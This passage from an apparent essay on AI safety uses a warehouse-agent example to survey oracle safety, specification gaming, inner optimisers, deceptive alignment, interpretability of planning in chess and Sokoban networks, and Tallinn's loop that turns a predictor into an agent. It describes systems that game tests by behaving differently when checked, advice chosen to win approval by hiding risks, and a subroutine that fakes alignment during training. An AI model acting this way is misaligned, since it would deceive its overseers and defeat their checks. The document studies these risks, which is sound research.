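Yudkowsky's objection applies to the first rule, which selects an explanation based on its effect on the manager. The second rule scores only the text. A program with a fixed display, such as a map and a table of risks, does not choose between explanations.

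Karnofsky replied that developers had often built displays that let people understand programs that work very differently from a human mind. Yudkowsky doubted that this would continue to work, and pointed to the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings. The entry blended 107 algorithms, and people would struggle to say why it made a particular prediction. A fixed display keeps the program from selecting its effects on the user, but people may not understand what it shows.

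### What a hard question could use up

Tallinn was concerned about what the predictor might do before it gave any answer. In a phone call on 10 May 2011, he said that an oracle must not, for example, turn the whole planet into computing hardware to produce an answer or check it. A week later he proposed asking people who design seemingly safe oracles what their oracle would do if given a really hard question. His example was whether P equals NP, the open problem of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. He assumed that the oracle would prefer a future in which it had answered the question, would have powerful subsystems working towards that, and might know physics better than people do. The designer would have to explain what guarantees that the calculation has no harmful side effects.

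Karnofsky based his case on the program's code. In the emails that he and Tallinn published, he had already reduced his idea to two lines of code. The first calls `prediction_function` on some data and a hypothetical action, and the second is `print $prediction;`. On 21 June he wrote that he saw no function in his longer sketch that could obtain hardware, rewrite the program or build another AI. The program could suggest these actions, but it had no step for carrying them out.

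Tallinn replied the next day that he and Karnofsky had agreed to assume the program could do every intellectual task better than the best human teams. He said this made the prediction function "a rug" under which they had swept all the potential problems. Karnofsky disagreed. He wrote that a computer comparing several actions has to estimate the consequences of each one without performing it, as people do when they think ahead. He regarded prediction as a formula applied to data, and computers already calculate complicated formulas without interfering in the world.

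Yudkowsky later gave a reason to examine how a predictor computes its answers. Researchers took 30 years to find a method that solves any position of a Rubik's Cube in at most 20 moves, and they did it by inventing new programs and running them on a cluster of computers. A predictor that outdid people at such problems would also have to do research and write its own code. It would then run programs that no engineer had read, with its own permissions. The file-deleting candidate shows why those permissions matter.

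Karnofsky was right that nothing in his code implies that the program prefers a future containing the answer, because a program can score possible proofs without scoring possible futures. But as Tallinn pointed out, the sketch does not settle how a predictor that strong would work internally.

Even a harmless calculation uses resources. Suppose a program searches for a proof that settles P versus NP and stops only when it finds one. If no proof exists, it will run until someone stops it. If it runs on a single computer with a time limit, it will use some electricity and then report that it found no proof.

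The result could be more expensive if engineers let the program rent extra computers whenever it has more proofs to check. Suppose each extra line multiplies the number of possible proofs by ten, and checking all six-line proofs costs one cent. Checking all 12-line proofs would then cost $10,000, and checking all 15-line proofs would cost $10 million. The search's metric leaves out cost, so the program keeps spending until it reaches a limit that somebody has set.

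To take resources that nobody has made available, the program must also have ways to take them in its search space, and something must lead it to select those options, such as a prediction that more hardware would help. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine could meet both conditions if its axioms described the physical world. A prediction function with fixed memory, a time limit and no network connection doesn't meet either condition, and those limits would be a reasonable answer to Tallinn's test question.

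### The circuit that became a radio

Limits on a program's actions work only as well as the designers understand the equipment. *The Evolved Radio*, by Bird and Layzell, describes a search that used its equipment in a way nobody had planned. Layzell wanted an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, with a target of 25,000 times a second. Engineers normally set the rate with a capacitor, but he supplied only ten transistors on a board of programmable switches. An evolutionary search chose the switch settings and measured how each circuit behaved.

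Transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, so early trials that rewarded only oscillation gave the search nothing to build on. Layzell therefore rewarded any strong output, even noise. With this change, 10 of 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target rate.

Some other circuits scored well without oscillating steadily. They amplified radio waves from nearby computers, with the metal tracks on the circuit board acting as an aerial. The signals were steady enough over each two-millisecond measurement to earn a good score. The search had no model of radio, computers or the laboratory. It kept the settings with the highest scores, and some of those settings happened to make a receiver.

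Other circuits depended on their surroundings in different ways. Some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Others worked only while connected to the oscilloscope used to measure them. Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not realistically have produced the radio, because its programmer must specify in advance which outside influences can affect a circuit. The search could exploit radio waves because it tested every candidate on real hardware.

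The radio received signals from its surroundings but did not change its surroundings. The case shows that a search can use features its designers left out of their description, which is weaker evidence of danger than an example of damage would be. The most likely harm would come later, if a company installed the circuit as an oscillator somewhere without the same radio signals.

Software offers similar opportunities. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes GenProg, an evolutionary system that repairs faulty programs. Researchers gave it a sorting program and tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which passed because an empty list has nothing out of order. When another project limited processor time, GenProg produced programs that slept forever, since sleeping did not count towards the limit.

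The same collection describes Ofria's experiment on digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves and mutate. He wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. After each mutation, his system tested the new organism separately and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level at first but later rose. The test always used the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs.

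Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the normal environment. Certain tasks sped up copying, and organisms evolved that performed them only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could copy itself faster afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates over many generations. Unlike a person cheating in an examination, the organisms didn't need to understand the test. Random changes were enough to produce this behaviour, because the test removed organisms that copied faster while being tested.

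### How far blind search can reach

These exploits all helped a candidate within a single test. A harmful plan with many steps is much harder to find by chance. Suppose a plan has 20 steps with ten options at each, and only one of the 10²⁰ possible sequences works. If the score rises only when the whole plan succeeds, a blind search may have to try every sequence. If every correct step raises the score, the search can try the ten options for the first step, keep the best, and move on to the second, so it needs at most 20 × 10 = 200 trials.

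| When the score rises | Trials needed at most | Time at 1,000 trials a second |
|---|---|---|
| After every correct step | 200 | 0.2 seconds |
| After every five correct steps | 400,000 | About 7 minutes |
| After every ten correct steps | 20 billion | About 230 days |
| Only after all 20 steps | 10²⁰ | About 3 billion years |

Researchers who study learning by trial and error call this kind of problem a combination lock. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) describes a version in which a wrong choice ends the attempt, so a learner that does not adapt its exploration has to guess every step correctly in one attempt. *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses a lock with 100 steps and ten options at each, so random choices would open it with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

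Better exploration can overcome some of this difficulty. *PC-PG* (2020) tested learners on locks that give a small penalty for each correct step, which makes the locks even harder to open. A standard learning method, PPO, opened locks with two steps but failed on longer ones because the penalties steered it into dead ends. With a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, PPO succeeded about half the time. The paper's own method, which explores more systematically, opened locks of every length tested.

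A bonus for unfamiliar situations is a form of intermediate reward, even though it is unrelated to the designer's goal. A search that uses one can therefore get far even when its main metric isn't improving. But these learners could try the lock again after every mistake. A program breaking into a company's network by trial and error would probably set off an alarm long before it found the right sequence.

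Knowledge of the world also shortens the search. If a language model proposes the steps and gets each one right half the time, a 20-step plan will succeed about once in a million attempts. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, the plan will succeed about once in eight attempts. A world model also lets a planner discard bad sequences without trying them in the world. The planner still needs some estimate of which partial plans are promising, or it will have 10²⁰ sequences to simulate.

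A blind improver could come to delete a file, since deleting it takes one command and may raise the score immediately. It is very unlikely to copy itself to another computer, hide the copy and pay for its electricity, unless each of those steps raises its score.

### A chess program and a text predictor

Ordinary chess programs are a common example of powerful optimisation that stays within its domain. They have been stronger than any human player for years, but they search only over legal moves, so making them even stronger only improves their choice of legal moves.

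A 2022 essay, *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, argues that removing an AI system's goals does not make it safe. Its example is an imagined text predictor that is very capable but has no wants, no memory between answers and no long-term plans. A user asks how to get a lot of paper clips by tomorrow, and the predictor suggests two online shops. When the user asks for a better way, the predictor supplies a short program that prompts it for ideas, prompts it to write code for each idea, and runs the code.

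The program is an agent, though the predictor had no goal of becoming one. The predictor was good at finding answers, and running many ideas at once was a good answer to the question. According to the essay, the danger comes from this ability to find highly effective solutions. Agents are among the most effective solutions, so a strong enough search will tend to find them.

This refutes a common extension of the chess argument, that a system must be safe if it only produces text. A text predictor has a narrow metric, but its search space includes every program that someone could write down. It does not refute the chess argument itself, because even a perfect chess move cannot contain a program. AlphaDev falls between a chess engine and a text predictor. Its sorting routines run in widely used software, but they are short sequences of instructions that can do little except move and compare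 numbers.

The essay's argument is less convincing about what happens next. In the main version of the story, the user reads the program and does not run it, so no harm follows. The essay says that refusing would be harder if an intelligent agent were trying to get the user to run it. In another version the user runs the program, but the essay says that it might crash or only place a large number of orders. The catastrophe requires many copies of the predictor to correct their mistakes, coordinate and improve the system they form. The essay supports this with a thought experiment but gives no evidence of how capable the predictor would have to be.

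The combination lock roughly shows how much capability matters. If the predictor got each of 20 steps right 99% of the time instead of 90%, the chance of the program working on the first run would rise from about 12% to 82%. A person also has to decide to run the program, unless engineers have automated that step, as they did in the Self-Taught Optimizer and the Darwin Gödel Machine.

### When each route is open

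- **Actions.** This route is open when a part's candidates, in use or under test, can change something outside the task. The engineer has to check the permissions of the running program as well as the planner's list.
- **Outputs.** Someone or something must carry out the output. The output must also be able to cause harm, either because it can contain a wide range of instructions or because the part selects it for its effect on the recipient.
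- **Resources.** A part can use too much computing power or money when its metric leaves out the cost and nobody has set a limit. To take resources that nobody has made available, it also needs suitable actions and a reason to select them.
- **Exploited features.** The part must test its candidates on real equipment or software that has some feature able to raise the score. A search without knowledge of that feature can find it if the gain comes at once or in small steps that each pay.

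In the warehouse, the improver needs the closest inspection because it has to run the new code among its candidates, and the planner relies on whichever version it selects.

| Part | Actions | Outputs | Resources | Exploited features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model, during training | Changes only its own parameters | Forecasts that the planner uses | Computing time, up to the training limit | Accidental patterns in the records |
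| Utility function | None | Scores that the planner uses | Very little | None, because it does not search |
| Planner | The delivery plans on its list | Instructions that drivers follow | More computing time for longer plans | Errors in the world model |
| Improver | Anything its candidate programs have permission to do | A new world model | More computing time for each candidate | Flaws in the test or the computer that runs it |

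## Checking whether a learned part has goals of its own

So far, each part of the warehouse agent has done the job it was designed to do. Training does not guarantee this, because it selects a network by its score on examples, not by how it computes its answers. Two networks with the same score may work differently inside, and one might run a search with an objective that no engineer wrote.

A label can also be wrong simply because the world model is poor. Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026) found that some world models leave key physical properties out of their internal summaries, especially in fast-moving environments, and that planning with those models fails. Such a model has no goal of its own, so an inspector should rule out this problem before looking for goals.

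### What an inner optimiser is

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. A training procedure is an optimiser because it searches over a network's parameters. If the resulting network also runs a search, it is an inner optimiser, which the paper calls a "mesa-optimizer". The score that guides its search is its inner objective.

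We cannot tell from behaviour alone whether a system meets the definition, because the definition depends on how the system works internally. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a designer optimised it for that, but the cap does not search for anything. Likewise, a network that recognises successful deliveries may apply thousands of rules of thumb without comparing any options.

An inner objective can differ from the training metric because training checks only the outputs. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that earns reward for reaching the door in a maze, where every door in training is red. An agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things would earn the same reward during training. They would behave differently only in a maze with blue doors and red objects, which they would not encounter until after training.

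### When training might produce one

Hubinger and colleagues argue that search becomes more useful as tasks become more varied. Training can either tune a network's responses to each kind of task or build a search that works out a response when the task arrives. In their simplified model, the total optimisation applied to each task is

(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*.

Here *P* is the optimisation the training procedure can supply, *N* is the number of kinds of task, *x* is the optimisation the network itself does on each task, and *f*(*x*) is the optimisation training must use to build a network that can do *x*. Suppose *P* is 1,000 units, and building a search that supplies 10 units per task takes 400.

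| Kinds of task | Tuned responses only | With an inner search |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 / 10 = 100 | 600 / 10 + 10 = 70 |
| 40 | 1,000 / 40 = 25 | 600 / 40 + 10 = 25 |
| 100 | 1,000 / 100 = 10 | 600 / 100 + 10 = 16 |

Tuning the network's responses directly during training works better with ten kinds of task, but the inner search works better with a hundred because the network can direct the whole search at its current task.

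The paper gives several other conditions that favour inner optimisers:

- Training may favour compact solutions, and a program that solves any maze can be shorter than a list of turns for one long maze.
- A larger network can represent more algorithms, and one that stores intermediate results has more time to search.
- People plan, so a network that predicts people may learn how to plan and use the same machinery for other purposes.

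Restricted tasks and penalties on running time make a learned part less likely to develop a search of its own. So does a search that engineers have already built into the system, because the learned part gains less from adding another. Most training also changes a network in small steps, so it may never reach a complete search if a partial one is useless. The paper offered these as hypotheses and did not test them. It says that machine-learning systems in 2019 did not produce dangerous inner optimisers and that nobody knew whether later ones would.

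In the warehouse, the conditions point mainly to the improver.

| Learned part | In favour of an inner optimiser | Against |
|---|---|---|
| World model | It predicts drivers and customers, who plan | The planner already searches over delivery plans |
| Utility function | Very little, since recognising a delivery needs no search | The task is narrow and the calculation is short |
| Improver, if it uses a language model | Every program is different, and the model is large, can write down intermediate results and has learned from human text | A propose-and-test loop already does part of the searching |

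### Byrnes on predictive learning

In a forum discussion of LeCun's design, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes was moderately optimistic that a world model can remain only a world model. He argued that engineers can tailor its data structure and learning algorithm narrowly to modelling the world. He said the same of the value function, which predicts how good a situation is.

Suppose the warehouse model stores only a driving time for each road and the probability that it is open. After each day, the learning rule moves these numbers towards what happened. The model has nowhere to store a plan, and the rule never rewards a forecast for its effect on deliveries. If the bridge is open on 90 days in 100, a forecast of 0.96 would be enough to send the vans over it. But its average squared error is 0.0936, compared with 0.0900 for the correct forecast, so the rule would lower it towards 0.90.

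A large neural network keeps only one of the two parts of this protection. It can represent many algorithms, including search, so its data structure no longer rules out a plan. For example, it might forecast which road a driver will take by comparing the driver's options and choosing the fastest. The learning rule would keep that search if it improved the forecasts, but it would still penalise a forecast distorted to change where the vans go.

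Others in the discussion disagreed about how strongly training would favour inner optimisers. One argued that LeCun's system is already an optimiser, so training has little reason to create another, which fits what Hubinger and colleagues say about built-in search. Another replied that every module has to optimise something to do its job. The bottle cap is a counterexample, since it does its job without optimising anything, but the reply is more convincing for a module that must predict people who plan.

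A more serious objection was that LeCun assumes, without defending this, that training will keep the world model separate from the actor. Byrnes's argument depends on that separation. If training also adjusts the world model based on how well the resulting actions turn out, it may preserve a distorted forecast that leads to a better score. Designers do not always keep the learning signals apart. For example, LeWAM's shared encoder learns from predicted states and recorded actions together.

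### Cohen and Hutter on imitation

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter, the researcher who defined AIXI, defend a related kind of predictor, one trained to predict what a person would do in a given situation. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, so a system that did would be a very poor imitation of a person, and training pushes towards good imitations. Cohen and Hutter then answer six arguments that an imitator could cause human extinction anyway. Most of these arguments involve a subroutine that takes over the system for its own ends.

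In one scenario, the imitator needs a subroutine to decide what to calculate next. The subroutine aims at accurate predictions and concludes that it could make better ones if it controlled more computers. Cohen and Hutter reply that the subroutine would need a model of what its actions do. A simple model limits their effects to the current calculation, which ends when the prediction appears. A more complicated model adds effects on the physical computer and the outside world. The subroutine's choices have never visibly affected anything outside the calculation, so both models fit its experience equally well, and it is unlikely to give the more complicated one much weight. It may model the world in detail, as it must to predict people, without representing its own choices as a way to change it.

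Layzell's circuit is a partial counterexample, because the search that produced it exploited radio waves without any model of them. Cohen and Hutter accept that a calculation might affect the world through a hardware flaw, but they think this is very unlikely to happen by accident, because engineers build computers to behave as specified during normal use. Layzell's transistors were loosely connected and lacked this safeguard.

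Another argument is that an imitator of people must be able to imitate their planning, so it would contain a planning routine, which might find that controlling people serves its ends. Cohen and Hutter answer that such a routine needs a goal, a list of actions and a model as inputs, and that it outputs only a plan in the computer's memory, which something else would have to carry out. If the warehouse model works out how a driver could get home early, it uses that plan to forecast the driver's route.

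The argument they examine at greatest length is deceptive alignment, which they adapt from Hubinger and colleagues. A subroutine with a lasting goal recognises that it is in training. It lets the network imitate people well so that training will leave its parameters alone, and pursues its goal after the system goes into use. Cohen and Hutter make two objections:

1. The subroutine's task gives it no reason to believe that its world continues after the next change to the parameters. Hubinger and colleagues assume that it would form this belief naturally.
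2. During training, the subroutine does nothing except approve an imitation that another part of the network has computed. A constant "yes" would work equally well, so training should gradually convert the subroutine's parameters to something that improves the predictions.

They admit the second objection is not conclusive. It depends on the network's architecture and becomes more complicated when the subroutine and the imitator share parameters.

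Cohen and Hutter deal with the other three arguments more quickly. The first is that "do this optimally" may be a simpler description of human behaviour than "do this as a person would". They reply that the description has to fit all the training data, and people plainly do not plan optimally. The second is that the imitator may continue a story about an AI that takes over the world. They reply that the human author it is imitating would not know how to take over the world. The third is that the imitator may model its data as a broadcast from intelligent beings in another world, who will later insert harmful "mistakes". They reply that an explanation without the beings fits the same data and is simpler.

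Only some of Cohen and Hutter's arguments apply to the warehouse. Their opening argument depends on imitating people, so it has little bearing on a model of roads and parcels. Their points about limited calculations and wasted parameters apply to any predictor trained on fixed records. None of their arguments cover the planner, and they regard sufficiently competent long-term planning agents as an extinction risk. Their arguments also don't cover an improver built on a language model if developers have trained that model further to succeed at tasks, because it is then no longer a pure imitator.

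### Look-ahead in a chess network

Some trained networks calculate future steps internally. Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a separate search program. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search program. On its own, the network chooses a move in one pass through 15 layers. They used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version did not.

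The researchers mainly used activation patching. They ran the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered version, for example with one piece added. They then copied the internal numbers for a single square from the altered run into the original and measured how much less likely the network became to choose the correct move. If the network looks ahead, its choice should already depend on the numbers for the square where the player will move after the opponent's reply.

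In the tenth layer, changing the numbers for that square lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Doing the same for the most influential of the 61 squares with no special role lowered them by 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to about 37%. Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe, a small program used to read a particular fact from a network's internal numbers. It identified the player's next move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% when applied to a network with random parameters.

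"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" tests look-ahead along a single line of play, but not whether the network compares several lines. The result therefore does not show that the network performs search as Hubinger and colleagues define it.

Later work on the same network found that look-ahead does not always determine the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer favoured the correct move but the final output was wrong. The look-ahead mechanism was working normally, but later layers had shifted the choice towards safer-looking moves, often away from a sacrifice that would have won. When the researchers adjusted the network's internal numbers to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same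 adjustment gained 519 solutions and lost 129.

### Planning in a Sokoban network

Better evidence of planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can ruin a level with one bad push. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error, with no built-in world model or planner. The network trained on varied levels and had a memory that carried results from one step to the next. Hubinger and colleagues expected both features to favour inner search.

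Bush and colleagues trained probes to read, for each square, the direction from which the player would next enter it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Together, the probes' outputs formed a map of the network's plan. The plans grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network changed some of them when a route turned out to be blocked. The plans also improved while the researchers made the player stand still for five steps.

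To find out whether the network was using these plans, the researchers designed levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They then changed its memory by adding numbers that marked squares on the short route as never used and pointed the network towards the long one. They counted the intervention as a success if the network then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the test with numbers of similar size taken from untrained probes.

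| Layer changed | Player rerouted: trained probe | Player rerouted: untrained probe | Box rerouted: trained probe | Box rerouted: untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The untrained probes sometimes worked, so a high success rate for the trained probes would have meant little without that comparison. The gap between the two in the third layer is convincing. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker, since it is mostly examples of plans visibly improving. Bush and colleagues also say it is still an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

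### Looking for plans in language models

Language models are harder to inspect because there is no game board to compare with their internal numbers. A probe may find information about a word the model will write later, even if the model isn't using that information. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) argues that a model is planning only if its representation of the later word also causes it to write earlier words that lead up to that word.

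In one experiment the paper describes, researchers changed a model's internal representation of the rhyme it was going to use in a line of verse. The model then wrote a different final word and also changed the words before it. A probe alone could not have shown that the representation affected what the model wrote.

*Where's the Plan?* (2026) likewise distinguishes information that could support planning from places in the network where changing that information affects the output. It suggests that such places appear only in models of particular sizes and architectures, even though probes can find strong signs of future words in models without them. This is a reason to distrust claims about planning that rest only on probes.

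### Search, objective and reach

It takes different evidence to show that a network contains a search, that it has its own objective, and that this objective is about the outside world. Finding a search does not establish the second claim, much less the third.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Chess network | Sokoban network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal search | The network compares possible plans by their predicted results | Look-ahead along one line, with no test of comparison | Good evidence of planning, with weaker evidence of comparison |
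| Internal objective | A score inside the network selects the plan, and changing the score changes the choice | Not shown | Not shown |
| Objective about the world outside the task | The score depends on things outside the task, and the network selects outputs to affect them | No evidence | No evidence |

In the Sokoban experiment, Bush and colleagues changed the network's plan. To show that the network had an internal objective, they would have had to find and change whatever made one plan score higher than another. The network might then, for example, start pushing boxes into corners by the best available route.

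The warehouse model's forecast of a driver's route could meet the first two conditions without meeting the third. The model would search over roads and score them by the driver's travel time. However, a short trip is the driver's goal, and the model uses it to predict which road the driver will take. To have an objective about the world, the model would have to choose forecasts based on how they affect the planner's actions.

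### When the parts are fused

These checks assume there is a separate world model to inspect. Beren Millidge argues in *Orthogonality is expensive* (2023) that trained systems often combine the model, the values and the planning because fully separating them takes too much computation. A separate world model has to learn facts that might matter for some future goal, and a planner has to search again at every step. A network trained for one goal can ignore facts irrelevant to that goal and learn to produce good actions directly.

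Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation", which summarises another of his posts, describes a spectrum from direct optimisers, which search for the best answer when a question arrives, to amortised optimisers, which evaluate a function they learned earlier. Capable systems, including people, seem to mix the two.

Suppose the warehouse planner takes 100 seconds to compare 1,000 delivery plans. The company trains a network to copy its choices, and the copy answers in a tenth of a second. Later the company adopts the square-root utility function to avoid days without deliveries. The original planner would switch to the slow road immediately, but the copy would keep sending vans over the bridge until someone retrained it, because the old utility function is only implicit in the choices it learned. An inspector examining the copy would find no line of code that scores parcels and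 no list of plans to shorten.

Training a network to copy a planner does not necessarily remove the search. Engineers trained Leela's network to match the results of a search program, and it learned some look-ahead. Millidge's argument is about efficiency, so designers can still keep the parts separate if they accept a less efficient system. The designers of the V-JEPA 2 robot arm did this and accepted slow planning.

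### What an inspector could test

An inspector could begin by checking that the warehouse model fits its label. A probe can test whether the model represents the state of the bridge, the position of each van and the number of parcels on board. If one of these is missing, that alone may explain bad plans.

If the model can run for more steps before it answers, the next test is whether doing so improves its forecasts of drivers' routes. If it does, the model may be searching. The inspector would then look for candidate routes inside the model, change one, and see whether the forecast changes to match. They would compare the result with the effect of random changes of the same size. One successful intervention is weak evidence, because it may have side effects, so *The Weight of Silence* (2026) applied six kinds of intervention to the hidden reasoning of a chess model.

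To look for an objective, an inspector has to separate things that always occurred together in training, as with the blue doors in the maze. The inspector can keep the weather and river level the same and change only the number of parcels that the slow road would deliver. The planner chooses the bridge only if the forecast is above 0.95 when that number is 95, or above 0.85 when it is 85. The true chance that the bridge is open is the same in both cases, so the forecast should be too. If the forecast keeps landing just above the threshold, that would suggest that something in the model is steering the vans toward the bridge. A smaller change may only reflect an accidental pattern in the records, such as busy days having worse weather, and the inspector would need to look inside the model to tell which explanation is right.

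Passing these tests shows good behaviour only in the cases the inspector tried. Ofria's digital organisms passed his test by behaving differently while he was testing them. Conversely, a network can contain a correct calculation and still give the wrong answer, as the chess network did. The inspector therefore needs to check both behaviour and internal mechanism.

It may be easier to use a part too simple to need these tests. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a table which stores a separate answer for every input can never be an inner optimiser. The company could forecast whether the bridge will be open by using a table of how often it was open at each river level. The forecasts might be slightly less accurate, but an engineer could read every entry.

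## Judging the parts once they are connected

An engineer can inspect every part of a system, find no general goal pursuit in any of them, and still end up with an agent after connecting them. The simplest example is Tallinn's "master" program, a short loop that queries a predictor for what to do and then does it.

### The "master" program

Tallinn first described the program on 13 May 2011, in the emails published in Karnofsky and Tallinn. He thought a powerful oracle would be inherently unstable even if it never tried to change anything, because someone could knowingly, or because of a bug, connect it to a trivial program with a measurable goal. His example was a program that repeatedly queries the oracle for which packets of data to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere.

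He did not write the program out. In Karnofsky's notation, a version for the warehouse might look like this:

```
utility_function = construct_utility_function("parcels delivered");
while (true) {
    $data = read_sensors();
    # Karnofsky's search, started afresh, finds $leading_action
    execute($leading_action);
}
```

The three new lines open the outer loop, close it, and fetch fresh data. The first line now contains a fixed goal instead of the user's request, and `execute` replaces `report`. The fresh data matters because the program now receives the results of each action and can plan around a failure. Karnofsky's original program worked from a fixed body of data, so it could not check whether its advice had worked.

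The program is this short only because it leaves out the details of how `execute` works. An adviser's list of actions might include "hire a lawyer", which a computer can do only by sending messages and money. Tallinn avoided this problem by using packets of data as the actions, since any connected computer can send them. Karnofsky agreed that adding the loop was probably, though not definitely, trivial. He pointed out that a program limited to sending data might accomplish less than an able-bodied person with plenty of money. That limit is weaker now that programs can order goods and run code on rented computers.

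### Misuse and the decision to attach it

Karnofsky's main reply was that people need not attach a master program. Google Maps does not drive a car unless someone connects the car to it, a step he called "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". He expected developers to ask a very capable AI for suggestions and consider them, and to let it act only once they were very confident that this was safe. He wrote that if he were a greedy owner, letting the AI modify itself and act on its own would be the last thing he would want.

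He worried more about a person using a powerful predictor to gain control of the world than about a program with a bad goal, because the predictor would help its owner get whatever the owner wanted. He considered it safe only in the hands of someone with good intentions, particularly someone willing to let other people impose checks. Research on giving AI good goals would not help against a malicious owner, who would ignore that research. Tallinn agreed that the risk of misuse made the predictor unsafe, and added that someone trying to take over the world might destroy it by accident, through a bug or an ambiguous question.

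Tallinn and Karnofsky disagreed more about the effects of competition. Tallinn expected rival groups to face strong pressure to reduce the time their predictors spent waiting for people. Karnofsky accepted this but thought it made little difference, because the first reckless owner could probably win by asking the program for weapons designs, without the program acting on its own.

Karnofsky's argument about misuse is convincing, but it does not show that the master program is unlikely. His example is also out of date, since companies now run self-driving taxis. If a hundred owners each have an independent 1% chance of attaching a master program, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. The harm would then depend on what that owner's program could do.

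### Four capacities of an agent

The predictor lacks some of the capacities an agent needs, and the malicious user and the master program supply the same ones. An agent needs a goal, awareness of its situation, the ability to plan, and a means of carrying out its plans. One system can have all four, as a person does, or several systems can supply them together.

| Arrangement | Goal | Awareness of the situation | Planning | Carrying out plans |
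|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver using Google Maps | Driver | Program and driver | Program | Driver |
| Company run by a board | Duty to shareholders | Board and employees | Board | Employees |
| Doctor treating an unconscious patient | Patient's known wishes | Doctor | Doctor | Doctor |
| Malicious user with a powerful predictor | User | Predictor and user | Karnofsky's loop | User |
| Predictor with a master program | First line of the program | Predictor and sensors | Karnofsky's loop | `execute` |

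In the last row, the predictor has no goal and the outer loop contains no information about the world. Together they can choose actions for their effect on the world, so a system can be capable of general goal pursuit even when none of its parts are.

A system can have all four capacities and still be incapable of general goal pursuit. A satnav connected to a self-driving car has all four, but it can only choose roads. The combined system can pursue goals generally only if its goal concerns the world outside the task, its planner has many kinds of action to choose from, and its predictor models enough of the world for the planner to use them well.

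The capacities also can't always be separated cleanly. Awareness includes observing and understanding, and a good agent uses its goal to decide what to observe next. A plumber looking for a leak checks the pipes and ignores the wallpaper. A world model that learns from whatever records it receives is therefore easier to keep separate from the goal than one that requests new observations. The planning part might also have its own aim, as a financial adviser might aim to earn commission, and only inspecting that part could reveal it.

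### Drexler's AI services

Most designs that join all four capacities put them in a single powerful system. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler (2019) argued that developers could instead obtain very general abilities from a large collection of AI services. Rohin Shah's summary of the report defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time.

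Drexler's main example is a translation service, which might improve by learning psychology, history and chemistry, since all of them help it understand a text. But its task ends when it returns the translation. Training it for both quality and efficiency would concentrate its computation on translating, and it would gain nothing from a plan to acquire more computers. Broad knowledge therefore need not lead to strategic behaviour. A collection of services can become general because one of its services is building new ones.

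In this scheme, the collection of services can improve without any single system rewriting itself. One service might design better training methods, another might test them, and a third might use them to build a better translator. The improved methods also help build better research services. Each finished product can stay unchanged while people test it. Drexler thought research on basic methods could run quickly with little human guidance, but applications would need much more guidance because developers have to find out what people want. He also expected people to keep control of strategic decisions, where the stakes are high and speed matters less than in a battle or a market.

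Drexler distinguished planning advice that aims at good results from advice that aims at being accepted. In the earlier warehouse example, the planner gave a higher score to an explanation that hid the bad days because it made the manager more likely to approve the plan. If the planner instead scored each explanation by the deliveries that would follow if the manager approved the plan, both explanations would score 97 parcels, and hiding the risk would not raise the score. Drexler conceded that commercial competition might still favour systems whose advice is misleadingly attractive.

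A collection of services may also have no single goal. Suppose three services vote on delivery plans A, B and C. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. By two votes to one, the group prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Each service's ranking is consistent, but no utility function can reproduce the group's preferences, because it would have to score A higher than itself. This shows only that connected parts need not form an agent. A master program that gave all three services the same utility function to maximise would remove the inconsistency.

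Drexler's list of risks includes services that empower bad actors and services that help someone build a dangerous agent. He did not claim that his model would be safe by default, and he called for further study of the conditions under which a collection of services might begin to behave like an agent.

### A bounded service can produce an unbounded plan

Wei Dai, a researcher commenting on Shah's summary, asked why someone would not assemble services into an agent, or use them to design one. Drexler expected responsible developers to have time to prepare defences before powerful agents appeared. Dai saw no reason for that delay, since a strategic planner might be available as a service and could become part of the agent.

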